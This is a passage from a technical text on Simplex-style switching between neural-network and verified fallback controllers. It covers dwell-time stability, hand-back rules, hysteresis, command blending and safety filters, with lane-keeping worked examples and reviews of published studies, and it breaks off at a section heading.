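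A waiting time that guarantees stability when it separates every pair of consecutive switches may fail when it holds only on average, so an engineer who has tested a fixed waiting time cannot assume the same value is safe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

### One function for both controllers

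A function that decreases under both controllers is called a *common Lyapunov function*. If one exists, a switch cannot increase it, so μ is 1, ln μ is zero, and the controllers can alternate as quickly as the hardware allows without causing instability.

Two lane-keeping programs that command −y − w and −y − 2w pull the car towards the middle equally strongly, but the second opposes its sideways speed twice as strongly. The function V = y² + yw + w² changes at the rate −(y² + yw + w²) under the first and −(y² + 2yw + 3w²) under the second. Both rates are negative everywhere except at the target, so the car settles under any sequence of switches between the programs. The gentle and firm controllers in the earlier lane example share no such function, since one would have prevented the car's swings from growing.

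*Stability of switched systems*, by Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, gives a test that can show a common function exists without searching for one. The simplest case is a pair of stable matrices for which A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. The order in which the controllers act then makes no difference, so the machine ends up where it would have if each had acted once, without interruption. Both would have brought it closer to rest. The full test allows the two products to differ, as long as the differences, the differences formed from those, and so on eventually become zero. Liberzon and colleagues prove that stable matrices that pass this test always have a common function in the form of an ellipse or ellipsoid.

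The two lane-keeping programs above fail the test although they share a function, so failing it doesn't prove that a pair lacks one. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* points out that such a test establishes stability under every possible sequence of switches, so it cannot show that a pair is stable under the intended switching rule if the pair is unstable under another.

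### What changes when one controller is a neural network

The average dwell-time theorem requires both controllers to be stable, with known rates of decay, and a learned controller may not be stable at all. Zhai and colleagues (2001), in *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems*, extended the average dwell-time approach to families with unstable members, and the calculation above shows what such an extension needs. Suppose the function can grow at a rate of up to γ while the learned controller is in charge, and the fallback is in charge for a share s of the time. The machine settles if

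λs − γ(1 − s) > ln μ/τ.

With λ = 2, μ = 10, γ = 0.5 and a switch every five seconds on average, the fallback must be in control at least 39 per cent of the time.

However, nobody knows γ for a neural network. Finding it would require bounding the network's behaviour for every state and camera image it might receive, which is the kind of proof Simplex is meant to avoid. The formula still shows which quantities affect stability, but it can't guarantee stability without that bound.

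The second obstacle is that a take-over can't be delayed. The drifting car in the earlier example reaches the line in 0.4 seconds, and in 1.15 seconds it would move a metre. Hespanha and Morse similarly warn that in nonlinear systems, a forced wait under the wrong controller can let the state grow without limit in finite time.

The system can therefore enforce a wait only while the fallback is in control. Waiting then is safe because the fallback can keep the machine in the recoverable set indefinitely. In the worst case, the network loses control almost as soon as it regains it, so there are two switches for every period of fallback control. To guarantee an average of 1.15 seconds between switches, each of those periods must last at least 2.3 seconds. Even then, the machine settles only if the network's periods in control meet the assumption about γ.

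Proofs exist for more realistic switching rules but are hard to obtain. Branicky analysed an aircraft with one controller that follows the pilot's commands and another that holds the angle between the wing and the oncoming air at its limit. The logic computes both elevator commands and applies the larger. Engineers had checked the stability of such systems mainly through extensive simulation. Branicky proved that a realistic class of them always settles, using a Lyapunov function that contains a logical choice. The proof assumes that the pilot has let go of the stick and that both controllers are linear. The selection rule also helps because, unlike Simplex, it switches when the two commands are equal.

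### Staying safe and settling

The safety proof for the one-step take-over test needs none of these conditions, because it holds however often control switches. But it guarantees only that the state stays in the recoverable set. A machine with a correct take-over test may therefore stay within its safety limits and still never settle, because settling requires the state to approach the target over time. Meeting the dwell-time condition ensures that the machine settles, but a burst of switches may first carry it past a safety limit.

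The gentle network and firm fallback from the lane example can also illustrate the second case. Under the fallback, 2y² + w² never increases, so the states where it is at most 1.28 form a recoverable set that just reaches the offset limit of 0.8 metres. In this set, the fallback needs at most 1.64 metres per second squared of acceleration, which the steering can deliver. The switch logic now uses the one-step test instead of the slow alarm, but still returns control to the network when the car crosses the middle of the lane.

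Suppose a gust leaves the car crossing the middle at 0.9 metres per second. The fallback alone would let it swing out to 0.54 metres and then settle it. With both controllers, the network steers too gently, the test switches to the fallback shortly before the car reaches the edge of the set, and the fallback steers the car back to the middle. The car arrives there at about 0.94 metres per second, the network regains control, and the same thing happens on the other side. Although each controller is stable by itself, the car keeps weaving indefinitely within the limit, reaching a little under 0.8 metres on each side and completing a full weave about every five seconds.

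Branicky's condition helps to explain why frequent switching causes oscillation. Each takeover happens near the edge of the recoverable set, so the fallback's Lyapunov function starts from about the same value every time. The car's motion stays bounded if this starting value doesn't rise from one takeover to the next, but the car settles only if the value falls.

The original one-way design avoids this difficulty because a stable fallback brings the machine to rest if it stays in control. Earlier proofs for systems that choose among several controllers often relied similarly on showing that switching eventually stops. Hespanha and Morse observe that noise and disturbances usually keep it from stopping in practice, which is one reason they studied switching that continues but is slow on average.

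In the lane example, the repeated switching stops if the fallback keeps control for one more swing, about 2.2 seconds. The car next crosses the middle at 0.67 metres per second, and the network can then take over, let the car drift as far as 0.71 metres from the middle, and settle it without another take-over. We can calculate this because the network in the example follows a known formula. With a real network, the same wait would still give it a slower crossing to start from, but nobody could guarantee what it would do next.

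## Rules for handing control back to the learned controller

A hand-back is less urgent than a take-over because the fallback can keep the car in the recoverable set for as long as necessary. Designers can therefore choose the return rule for comfort and speed, and the rule can use slower computations than a take-over allows. Phan and colleagues require that the rule never return control in a state where the learned controller's command would immediately trigger a take-over. Running the one-step test on the first command after a hand-back meets this requirement. With this test in place, a poor return rule can still cause frequent switching or weaving, but it can't take the car out of the recoverable set.

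### No automatic return

According to Phan and colleagues, when a controller in the early Simplex systems proposed an unrecoverable command, it stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This rule prevents a switching cycle from starting and lets the person find out what went wrong before trying the controller again.

Luo and colleagues measured how much longer trips took in their simulated city under a one-way design than under Dynamic Simplex, which can return control to the network. The simulator's autopilot was the fallback. The median time to finish the first track was 251 seconds with the one-way design and 152 with Dynamic Simplex. On the third track, a long motorway, the medians were 565 and 362 seconds.

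On the second track, which ran through a suburb, the one-way design and the autopilot alone each failed all 30 runs, while the network alone failed only once. The one-way design's median safety score on this track was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 1 for both designs that could return control, although Luo and colleagues call it the safest of their three Simplex designs. Staying with the fallback permanently is safe only if the fallback itself is safe, and the autopilot used as the fallback here had not been verified.

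### A gap between the two thresholds

Hysteresis makes the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. The lane-keeping fallback might take over at 0.5 metres from the middle of the lane, as before, but return control only at 0.2 metres. The vehicle still drifts outwards at p = 0.2 metres per second under the network and moves inwards at q = 0.3 metres per second under the fallback, and each switch takes d = 0.1 seconds to take effect.

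With a gap g between the thresholds, the car moves back and forth over a distance of g + (p + q)d = 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 metres. It covers that distance once at each speed, so a full cycle takes 0.35 × (1/0.2 + 1/0.3) = 2.9 seconds.

| Gap between thresholds | Sideways swing | Period | Switches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cm | 0.42 s | 4.8 |
| 0.1 m | 15 cm | 1.25 s | 1.6 |
| 0.3 m | 35 cm | 2.9 s | 0.7 |

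The network is in control 60 per cent of the time in every row because the car always covers equal distances in the two directions. With a wider gap, the controllers switch less often, but the car weaves slowly from side to side, and passengers would notice a swing of 35 centimetres much more than one of 5.

Hysteresis works much better against sensor noise. In the earlier example of a car running parallel to the lane at 0.49 metres, noise alone caused about 8.5 switches a second. If the fallback returns control only below 0.4 metres, a reading has to be 9 centimetres too low, or 4.5 standard deviations, to cause a hand-back. At 20 readings a second, that happens about once every four hours. This stops the rapid switching, but the fallback then drives almost all the time, even though the network was steering well.

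The gap between the switching thresholds can also be so wide that the fallback never reaches the hand-back threshold. For example, a simple fallback that steers in proportion to the offset may settle slightly off centre in a steady crosswind. If it settles at 0.25 metres and the hand-back threshold is 0.2 metres, the learned controller won't regain control while the wind lasts.

### A minimum time under the fallback

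A timer achieves something similar without a second threshold. Suppose switching is instant and the fallback must keep control for at least 2 seconds after each take-over. In that time it moves the car 0.6 metres inwards, slightly past the middle. The network then takes 3 seconds to drift back out to 0.5 metres, so the cycle lasts 5 seconds and the swing is 0.6 metres. A fallback that stops the car in the middle would shorten the cycle to 4.5 seconds and reduce the swing to 0.5 metres.

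Both hysteresis and the timer slow the cycle down, but neither ends it if the network keeps steering outwards.

A timer limits the switching rate regardless of what triggers the take-overs, including flickering alarms. It also keeps the fallback in control for longer after each false alarm. The camera alarm, for example, wrongly flags one image in a hundred, or one every five seconds on average. If each take-over lasts a single control period, the fallback drives about 1 per cent of the time. With a 2-second minimum, it drives 29 per cent of the time.

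The waiting time depends on how long the fallback needs to recover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* used simulations to find this recovery time for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The fallback steered towards a point on the path one metre ahead. The simulations started the robot from 11,907 states on 100 random paths each, and counted it as recovered once it had stayed within 0.1 metres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The longest recovery from inside the recoverable set took 12.45 seconds, which was then used as the waiting time. After that wait, the switching logic returns control only if the robot is still inside the set.

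During the 12.45-second wait before control returns to the learned controller, the robot covers 6.2 metres at the fallback's top speed of 0.5 metres per second. One of the two simulated test tracks had sharp corners joined by straights of 7.5 and 10 metres, so a take-over at a corner left the fallback in control for most of the next straight. On this track, the learned controller alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. Simplex reduced the largest deviation to 0.708 metres, but the long wait removed almost all of the learned controller's speed advantage. The average speed fell to 0.492 metres per second, compared with 0.490 for the fallback alone. On a gently curving track, Simplex did not reduce the average speed, probably because the fallback was hardly ever needed.

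A worst-case waiting time is reliable only if the simulations used to set it include the worst case. With a deliberately undertrained learned controller, the robot strayed 0.936 metres on the track with corners, although the simulations had predicted at most 0.681 metres after a take-over. The paper attributes the difference to the corners, which the random paths did not reproduce. If the simulations missed the largest deviations, they may also have missed the longest recoveries.

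The paper suggests replacing the fixed wait with an average dwell time, which would allow some quicker returns but would need stricter monitoring. Another option would be to apply the paper's definition of recovery while the robot drives, and return control as soon as the robot has stayed within 0.1 metres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The fallback would then hand back control sooner after an easy recovery, instead of always waiting as long as the hardest one requires.

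The F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, also returns control when a condition is met, in this case a collision-free course, rather than after a fixed time. The manoeuvre itself separates the conditions for taking and returning control, because the system takes over in a dive and releases after the pull-up. The release condition doesn't depend on the pilot's state, so an unconscious pilot gets control back as readily as an alert one. However, holding control for longer would interfere with an alert pilot's flying.

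### Checking what the learned controller would do next

Returning control is pointless if the learned controller is about to repeat the mistake that caused the take-over. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore first simulates the machine under the learned controller for T control periods, starting from the current state. It returns control only if no command in the simulation would trigger a take-over. Phan and colleagues used T = 10 for an inverted pendulum and for an artificial pancreas, which regulates a diabetic patient's insulin.

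In the lane example, ten periods last half a second, and a network that drifts outwards at 0.2 metres per second moves the car 0.1 metres in that time. The check therefore returns control 0.4 metres from the middle, which gives 1.6 switches a second, the same as a fixed gap of 0.1 metres. But the gap now depends on how the network would steer. If the network would drift outwards at 0.6 metres per second, the car has to come within 0.2 metres of the middle first. If the network would steer towards the middle, the check can return control at once.

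A longer forecast can end the cycle. The drifting network takes 2.5 seconds to drift 0.5 metres from the middle of the lane. If the simulation covers more than that, it predicts a take-over from every position the fallback can reach on that side, and the fallback keeps control until the network's behaviour changes. That might happen because the road changes or because the network is retrained, which Phan and colleagues do while the fallback is in control. The drawback is that a network with a mild, persistent drift doesn't drive at all, even though it might have driven usefully for two seconds at a time.

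Phan and colleagues report that the system's behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact value of T, but they give no switching counts. Their check also needs a model of the learned controller's inputs. That is easy for a pendulum described by four numbers. For a lane-keeping network, the software would have to generate the camera images that the car would see half a second later, on a path it has not yet driven. If the machine or its surroundings behave randomly, a single simulation isn't enough, and Phan and colleagues note that checking the probabilities instead may take a lot of computation.

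For their third machine, a small rover crossing a field of obstacles, they used a distance rule and no simulation. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, and with safety margins the fallback takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. Control returns only when nothing is within 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can travel in five control periods, which rules out another take-over for at least four periods, or 0.4 seconds. (Their general formula for this kind of rule measures the distance to the farthest state that would trigger a take-over, where it should be the nearest. The rover's own condition is correct.)

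This rule takes little computation but ignores direction, so a wall beside the rover counts as much as one in front. The rover could never satisfy it in a corridor less than about 1.8 metres wide, however well the learned controller drove. The fallback took over at least once in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs it drove for about 16 seconds on average. Phan and colleagues don't say how many separate take-overs this involved. Their fallback stops the rover, picks a safe heading at random and drives that way until the return condition holds. This helps keep the rover from getting stuck, because the learned controller is unlikely to start again from the place where it failed.

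A more cautious check makes no assumptions about the learned controller, so it needs no model of the network. Phan and colleagues describe a 2019 framework by Desai and others that returns control only if the machine would stay safe for the next two periods whatever either controller did. For a lane-keeping car drifting outwards at 0.2 metres per second, the worst commands over two periods add 0.06 to y + w²/4, so this sum must be at most 0.74 instead of 0.8 before control returns. However, the check covers only the next tenth of a second.

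### A hand-back test from the barrier certificate

Damare and colleagues avoid simulation by using the barrier certificate h from their take-over test, which is positive where the fallback can keep the machine safe. Their rule returns control when

h ≥ mη|ḣ|,

where η is the control period, ḣ is the rate at which h is changing, and m is a number of periods greater than one. If h kept changing at its present rate, it would take at least m periods to reach zero. The state must also be far enough inside its permitted range that it can't leave within m periods under any command.

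In the lane example with m = 5, the range condition alone is strict. If the range allows offsets up to 0.8 metres and sideways speeds up to 1.8 metres per second, the learned controller can regain control only when the vehicle is within 0.35 metres of the middle of the lane and moving sideways at less than 1.3 metres per second.

The other condition depends on which controller's command is used to compute ḣ, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose the car is 0.3 metres from the middle and drifting outwards at 1.25 metres per second, so that h = 0.8 − 0.3 − 1.25²/4 = 0.11. If the network commands an outward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, ḣ is −2.5. The rule then requires h to be at least 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.63, so the fallback keeps control. But while the fallback is steering inwards as hard as it can, h stays constant and ḣ is zero. If ḣ is computed from the fallback's command,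 the rule therefore returns control at once, in the middle of the recovery.

Damare and colleagues say that the return rule does not affect safety, but this is true only if the take-over test also covers the network's first command after a hand-back, or if the return rule guarantees that this command would pass the test. Their switching logic, as written, applies the test only when the network already has control, so the first command goes unchecked. In this example, that command would raise y + w²/4 to 0.82, above the limit of 0.8.

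They also consider a stricter version, which guarantees m periods without a take-over by using the fastest rate at which h could change anywhere in the range. They reject it because it might leave the fallback in control for longer than they want. In the lane example, the fastest rate is 1.8 × 2 = 3.6, so h would have to be at least 0.9 for the network to regain control. That would never happen, because h is only 0.8 even when the car is standing exactly where it should.

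### Switch logic generated from a specification

The rules so far are added to a safety requirement such as "stay in the lane". In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) instead generate the switch logic automatically from requirements that include time. They write these requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating when conditions must hold. For example, a formula can require that whenever the car is more than 0.5 metres from the middle of the lane, it returns to within 0.2 metres of the middle in at most four seconds.

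The software turns each requirement into a small automaton with a clock, which enters a "bad" state if the deadline passes. It combines this automaton with models of the machine and the fallback, then computes every state the combined system can reach. If it runs out of new states without finding a bad one, the result is a recoverable set. Because the clock is part of the state, whether a position is recoverable depends on the time left. With a fallback that steers inwards at 0.3 metres per second, a car at 0.5 metres can still meet the deadline with one second left, but not with half a second.

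The method has no separate rule for handing control back and applies the one-step test in every period. But a requirement with a deadline can have much the same effect as hysteresis.

Maderbacher and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pair of connected water tanks. The water level in neither tank was allowed to rise above 0.8 metres, and if the level in the second fell below 0.12 metres, it had to be back up to 0.3 metres within 30 time units. One test replaced the learned controller with a program that never let any water in. The fallback took over at the last moment it could still meet the deadline and refilled the tank. The tank then drained again, so control alternated in a long, regular cycle.

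Another program let water in constantly, so the relevant limit was the upper one, a single threshold with no lower level that the water has to reach before the program may resume. This test ended in "rapid switching" with the tanks nearly full. Generating the logic from a specification therefore doesn't prevent chattering by itself. An engineer can add a lower level for resuming to the requirements, but the fallback must then provably meet the new deadline from every state in the recoverable set, which may shrink the set.

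While the machine runs, the software can also enlarge the set of states from which the fallback is proven safe. When a command from the learned controller would lead outside this set, the software tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from there too. If the proof fails, it can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set and add that sequence to the fallback. If either step succeeds, the same command can pass next time without the fallback taking over.

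On a simulated racetrack, Maderbacher and colleagues ran 15,000 control periods, or seven and a half laps, without computing a set of states in advance. When the software checked small regions around each new state, it successfully extended the set 2,945 times, and the fallback acted 123 times. With regions four times as wide in each direction, it needed only 803 extensions, but more proofs failed and the fallback acted 268 times. A proof took up to a second on a desktop computer, compared with 10 milliseconds for the ordinary test. A machine that can't wait that long has to let the fallback drive while the proof runs and use the result later.

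Enlarging the set prevents unnecessary take-overs and the hand-backs that follow them. It doesn't help when the learned controller really is steering off the track.

### Planning the hand-back

Dynamic Simplex, the design by Luo and colleagues, uses different logic for each direction of switching. Switching to the fallback has to be quick, so the logic compares the two controllers' immediate prospects. Because returning control to the learned controller can take longer, the logic for that switch searches through possible futures.

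To decide whether the fallback should take over, a neural network estimates the average speed and the likelihood of a collision under each controller in the current conditions. Luo and colleagues trained this network on 111,800 simulations (164 hours of driving) in varied weather and traffic and with faulty cameras. Each controller's score is its normalised speed minus its collision likelihood, and the fallback takes over if its score is higher. This doesn't prove safety, and a faster controller can keep control despite a somewhat higher collision risk because speed raises its score. Luo and colleagues assume that a real system would add a verified take-over test.

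The switch isn't quite immediate either. The idle controller doesn't run, which saves computing power, so it must process live data for a while to build up the recent history it lacks before its commands reach the car. This warm-up also delays the fallback when it takes over, and Luo and colleagues don't say by how long.

For a hand-back, the logic uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that estimates the value of a decision by simulating many possible sequences of later decisions and events. It works as follows:

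1. The search starts from the current state, with the fallback in control, and tries both keeping it and switching to the network.
2. Learned models supply what might happen next, such as a change in the weather, heavier traffic, a camera failure or an alarm.
3. The search decides again after each such event, and continues until the car has passed the next three stretches of road.
4. It adds up the scores along the way, giving each later score 90 per cent of the weight of the one before.
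5. After 500 simulated futures, the logic chooses the option that the search has come to favour.

The scores in this search include a penalty for switching, weighted by one half. The penalty is zero if the controllers have switched at most once, and otherwise ω/mₛ, where ω is the number of switches and mₛ is the largest number that could fit into the period the search covers. Suppose mₛ is 4. The first take-over adds no penalty, but handing control back makes ω equal to 2 and brings a weighted penalty of 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, equivalent to a rise of 25 percentage points in the likelihood of a collision. If the network would soon lose control again, ω rises to 3 and the weighted penalty to 0.375. The logic does not apply the penalty when deciding on a take-over, because the penalty could keep a dangerous controller in charge merely to avoid a switch.

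In addition to the search, the logic applies rules based on the road. It may return control on main roads, overpasses and motorways, but not at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

The comparison with the greedy rule described earlier used CARLA, a driving simulator. The table adds up the mean number of hand-backs per run over the four tracks, with 30 runs on each. It also includes the one-way design and a set of runs in which strong sun or heavy rain temporarily blocked cameras.

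| Cameras | Hand-backs, greedy rule | Hand-backs, planning | Unfinished runs of 120, greedy rule | Unfinished runs of 120, planning | Unfinished runs of 120, no hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 13.1 | 7.6 | 3 | 1 | 31 |
| Blocked temporarily | 11.8 | 13.8 | 21 | 3 | 30 |
| Blocked permanently | 14.4 | 13.4 | 33 | 6 | 31 |

Planning clearly reduced switching only when the cameras worked. With a permanently blocked camera, it handed control back more times than the greedy rule on two of the four tracks. With temporary blockages, it did so on all four, but left far fewer runs unfinished.

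The road rules had little effect on the number of hand-backs. With working cameras but without these rules, the planning version's total over the four tracks was 7.8 instead of 7.6. It failed four of the 30 runs on the motorway track, compared with none when the rules were in place. Luo and colleagues suggest that switching at high speed without slowing down first can destabilise the car. That is plausible, but the difference in failures could also be due to chance.

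A more thorough search reduced switching. The car switched an average of 6.25 times per run with 100 simulated futures per decision and 3.33 times with 2,000, but the time for each decision rose from 0.38 to 3 seconds. The fallback drives during the search, which has to restart if anything on the road changes, so heavy traffic could delay a hand-back. The journey was shortest with 500 futures, at 197 seconds, compared with 231 to 235 seconds for the other settings.

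These results are harder to interpret because the fallback autopilot failed every time it drove alone on the suburban track. In a standard Simplex system, keeping the fallback in control is always safe, and handing control back is risky. Here, though, returning control to the network could be the safer decision. In each row of the table, all 30 suburban runs without a hand-back failed, and they account for nearly all the failures in the last column.

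Luo and colleagues recorded switches, journey times, collisions and how much of the route the car completed, but did not report its position in the lane, steering movements or sideways acceleration. We can't tell from their results whether the car weaved less under the planning rule. A lower switch count isn't evidence of a steadier car, because in the lane example a 0.3-metre gap cut the switching rate to one-seventh but made the swing seven times as wide.

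## Blending or filtering commands instead of switching

A good return rule reduces the number of switches, but each switch still replaces one command with another in a single control period. Engineers can soften the change by mixing the two commands. If the network commands a sideways acceleration u_N and the fallback commands u_F, the car receives

u = (1 − β)u_N + βu_F,

where β is the fallback's weight. Simplex uses only two values, β = 0 while the network drives and β = 1 while the fallback drives. A blend also uses the values in between.

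### What intermediate weights do

Suppose the network steers outwards at 2 metres per second squared and the fallback steers inwards at 2. A hard switch gives the average jerk of 80 metres per second cubed calculated earlier. If β instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 over half a second, the jerk is only 8, but the car keeps accelerating outwards for the first half of that time. At the end of the ramp, it is a third of a metre further out than it would be after an immediate take-over, and its outward speed is 1 metre per second higher. A car at the edge of its recoverable set would leave the set during the ramp, so a gradual blend has to begin well inside it.

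The weight can also depend on the car's position. In the earlier example of bouncing control, the car drifted outwards at 0.2 metres per second under the network and inwards at 0.3 under the fallback, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. A single threshold at 0.5 metres produced 4.8 switches a second. If β instead rises evenly from 0 at 0.4 metres from the middle to 1 at 0.6 metres, the car's outward speed is 0.2(1 − β) − 0.3β. This is zero when β is 0.4, at an offset of 0.48 metres, and the car settles there without overshooting despite the delay. If the blending zone is narrower than about 3 centimetres, the delay makes the car weave again.

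The fallback was in control 40 per cent of the time during the chattering, and the steady blend that replaces it has the same average effect. The car no longer shakes, but it runs almost half a metre off centre for as long as the network keeps steering outwards. Jäger and colleagues warn of these unintended equilibria, in which a machine settles because the two controllers cancel each other out. They also note that a blend is hard to prove safe and stable, and that a designer who wants a proof may have to bring in the fallback earlier than necessary.

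### Weighted steering on a model car

Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues tested blending on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale car with a Raspberry Pi computer, in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (2019). *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) gives a longer account of the work.

One of the car's two controllers was a neural network that computed a steering angle from the camera image and the car's speed. The researchers trained it on 6,000 images recorded while a person drove. The other controller was a conventional lane-detection program that looked for one line in the left part of the image and one in the right. It steered straight if it found both and turned the wheels 30 degrees away from the visible line if it found only one. It classified 89.6 per cent of 3,000 test images correctly.

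The lane-detection program was safer than the network only up to about 0.35 metres per second. At 0.65 metres per second, it left the track 10 times in the curves, compared with 8 for the network. Neither controller was therefore a dependable fallback at every speed, and the researchers hoped that a mixture of the two would do better than either alone.

Their simpler version used fixed weights of 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the lane-detection program, which they found by trial and error. It blended the commands only when the two steering angles differed by more than a set threshold, and otherwise used the network's angle alone. The steering could still jump at the threshold, but only by a fifth of the difference between the angles. With a difference of 20 degrees, the jump would be 4 degrees, compared with 20 for a hard switch. The car also slowed down when the controllers disagreed and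 sped up when they agreed.

The other version learned its weights by *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. As the 2020 account describes it, the state consisted of the two steering angles, the two weights and the speed. In each control cycle, the software could raise, lower or keep the network's weight, in steps of 0.05, and do the same with the speed. Each action earned the reward

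r = v(1 − t),

where v was the speed and t depended on how many lane lines the program could see: 0 for both lines, ½ for one and 10 for none. Driving fast in the middle of the track therefore earned the most, and leaving the track at speed cost nine times what driving well at that speed earned.

Training began with equal weights, and five runs of 1,000 steps were enough for this small track. After training, the network's weight was about 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near curves and 0.80 in curves. The reward did not penalise abrupt steering, so any smoothness was a by-product. The reward also used the lane-detection program to determine whether the car was on the track, so that program's mistakes affected both training and steering.

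In the main comparison, each controller and each blend drove 10 laps, at speeds from 0.25 to 0.65 metres per second. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the car left the track 40 per cent less often with fixed weights than with the network alone, and 60 per cent less often with learned weights. With learned weights, the car averaged about 0.4 metres per second, slightly faster than with either controller alone, but it left the track three times at 0.65 metres per second.

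These figures don't isolate the effect of blending. The network and the lane-detection program each drove at a constant speed, while the blended versions varied their speed, and the researchers later grouped the blended versions' departures by speed. A car that varies its speed can drive at 0.65 metres per second on the straights and slow down for the curves, whereas the network had to take the curves at 0.65 too. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from slowing down for the curves.

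The study also cannot show that blending works better than switching, because its main comparisons include no hard-switched Simplex. The 2019 paper lists the weights such a design would use, where the network drives on the straights and the lane-detection program drives in the curves. However, its results for track departures, speed and computing time cover only the two single controllers and the two blends. The researchers criticise Simplex for its sudden transitions, but they did not measure jerk or how quickly the steering angle changed.

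Running both controllers and looking up the weights lengthened the control cycle from about 80 to 130 milliseconds. The researchers calculated that the car had to react within 9 centimetres of travel to stay on the track in a turn. Their formula limits its speed to 0.69 metres per second with the longer cycle and 1.1 with the shorter one. The extra work also overheated the car's computer. When the software moved the weight calculation to a nearby laptop or desktop to cool the computer, the average speed fell from 0.42 to 0.34 metres per second. A hard-switched Simplex that ran both controllers all the time would have had some of the same overhead.

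*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy* restricts the method to systems that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits, and leaves strict limits to future work. The method therefore suits a model car that can leave a strip of tarpaulin and drive back on, but not a car that must stay in its lane on a motorway.

### How a blend can break a safety limit

Suppose the car is drifting outwards, and to stay recoverable it must accelerate inwards at 0.5 metres per second squared or more. With outward acceleration counted as positive, the condition is u ≤ −0.5. The network commands +1 and the fallback commands −2. If the fallback has a weight of 0.2, the car receives

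0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4,

so it speeds up towards the line even though the fallback is steering correctly. DeepNNCar had the same weakness, since the lane-detection program's weight in the curves was about 0.2. If the network steered 30 degrees left and the program 30 degrees right, those weights would turn the wheels 18 degrees left.

To find the smallest safe weight, let b be the limit, so that safety requires u ≤ b. The network's command breaks the limit and the fallback's meets it, so u_F ≤ b < u_N. The blend is safe if

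(1 − β)u_N + βu_F ≤ b.

Rearranging gives β(u_N − u_F) ≥ u_N − b, and because u_N − u_F is positive,

β ≥ (u_N − b)/(u_N − u_F).

In the example, the fallback's minimum weight is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 2) = 0.5. A weaker fallback needs more weight. One that commanded only −0.6 would need a weight of at least 0.94, and the blend would hardly differ from a hard switch.

The limit b changes as the car moves, so no fixed weight below 1 is safe in every state. The car in the earlier take-over example had to accelerate inwards at about 0.65 metres per second squared to stay recoverable. With the network commanding +2 and the fallback −2, the minimum weight is 0.66. If the network steers inwards at 1, the minimum is zero. A table of weights learned for straights and curves can't distinguish these cases unless it also accounts for the car's offset and speed.

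The formula also assumes that every command on one side of a single limit is safe. This assumption fails when the car can pass an obstacle on either side. If the network steers left and the fallback steers right, each command is safe on its own, but an equal mixture drives the car straight into the obstacle. A hard switch avoids this because it sends only one controller's command at a time.

### Changing the command as little as possible

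If the software recalculates the minimum weight in every period, the blend sends u = b, the permitted command closest to the network's. A *safety filter* finds this command directly, without using the fallback's command. Hobbs and colleagues call the method *active set invariance filtering*.

The filter uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set of recoverable states and zero on its edge. A common condition on the command is

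ḣ ≥ −ch,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and c is a positive constant the engineers choose. This allows the car to use up its safety margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−ct) after a time t, so it never reaches zero. In each control period, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

- minimise (u − u_N)²
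- subject to ḣ ≥ −ch and the limits of the steering.

If the network's command meets both conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged. For a car that can steer and brake, u is a list of two numbers, and the filter minimises the sum of their squared changes. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this minimisation is a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves reliably.

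With h = 0.8 − y − w²/4 and ḣ = −w(1 + u/2), as in the earlier take-over test for the lane example, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(ch/w − 1).

This allows the car to accelerate outwards when there is plenty of margin. When h reaches zero, it allows only full inward steering, u = −2. The permitted acceleration falls steadily in between, so the correction grows gradually. The table shows this for a car drifting outwards at 0.5 metres per second, with c = 2 per second and a network that commands no sideways acceleration. The last column shows the command that the one-step Simplex test would produce with a full-effort fallback.

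| Offset (m) | Margin h (m) | Largest u the filter allows (m/s²) | Filter sends (m/s²) | Simplex sends (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.29 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.09 | −1.30 | −1.30 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | −1.70 | −1.70 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.02 | −1.86 | −1.86 | −2 |

Each row assumes the same speed. In practice the early corrections slow the car, so the filter never applies the large ones. If the car is moving at half a metre per second when it reaches 0.49 metres from the middle, the filter starts steering it inwards, and the correction peaks at about 0.6 metres per second squared. A larger c makes the filter act later and more sharply. With c = 10, it doesn't act until the car is 0.69 metres from the middle.

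Hobbs and colleagues list two properties a filter needs for its guarantee. Meeting the barrier condition must keep the machine inside the set, and every state in the set must have an available command that meets the condition. The lane condition has both, because full inward steering keeps h constant and the car can always apply it. The set also doesn't have to suit one particular fallback, so the filter can use the recoverable states that the gentler lane program's ellipse left out.

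However, a filter does not bring the car back to the middle. In the example, the car creeps towards an offset of 0.8 metres, 5 centimetres short of touching the line, and stays there until the network steers it back. A robot can get stuck in the same way if its network keeps driving straight at a pillar. The smallest safe change may be to brake, and the robot then stands in front of the pillar indefinitely. A Simplex fallback that backed away and returned control would instead produce the repeated attempts described earlier.

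### Why a filter can still chatter

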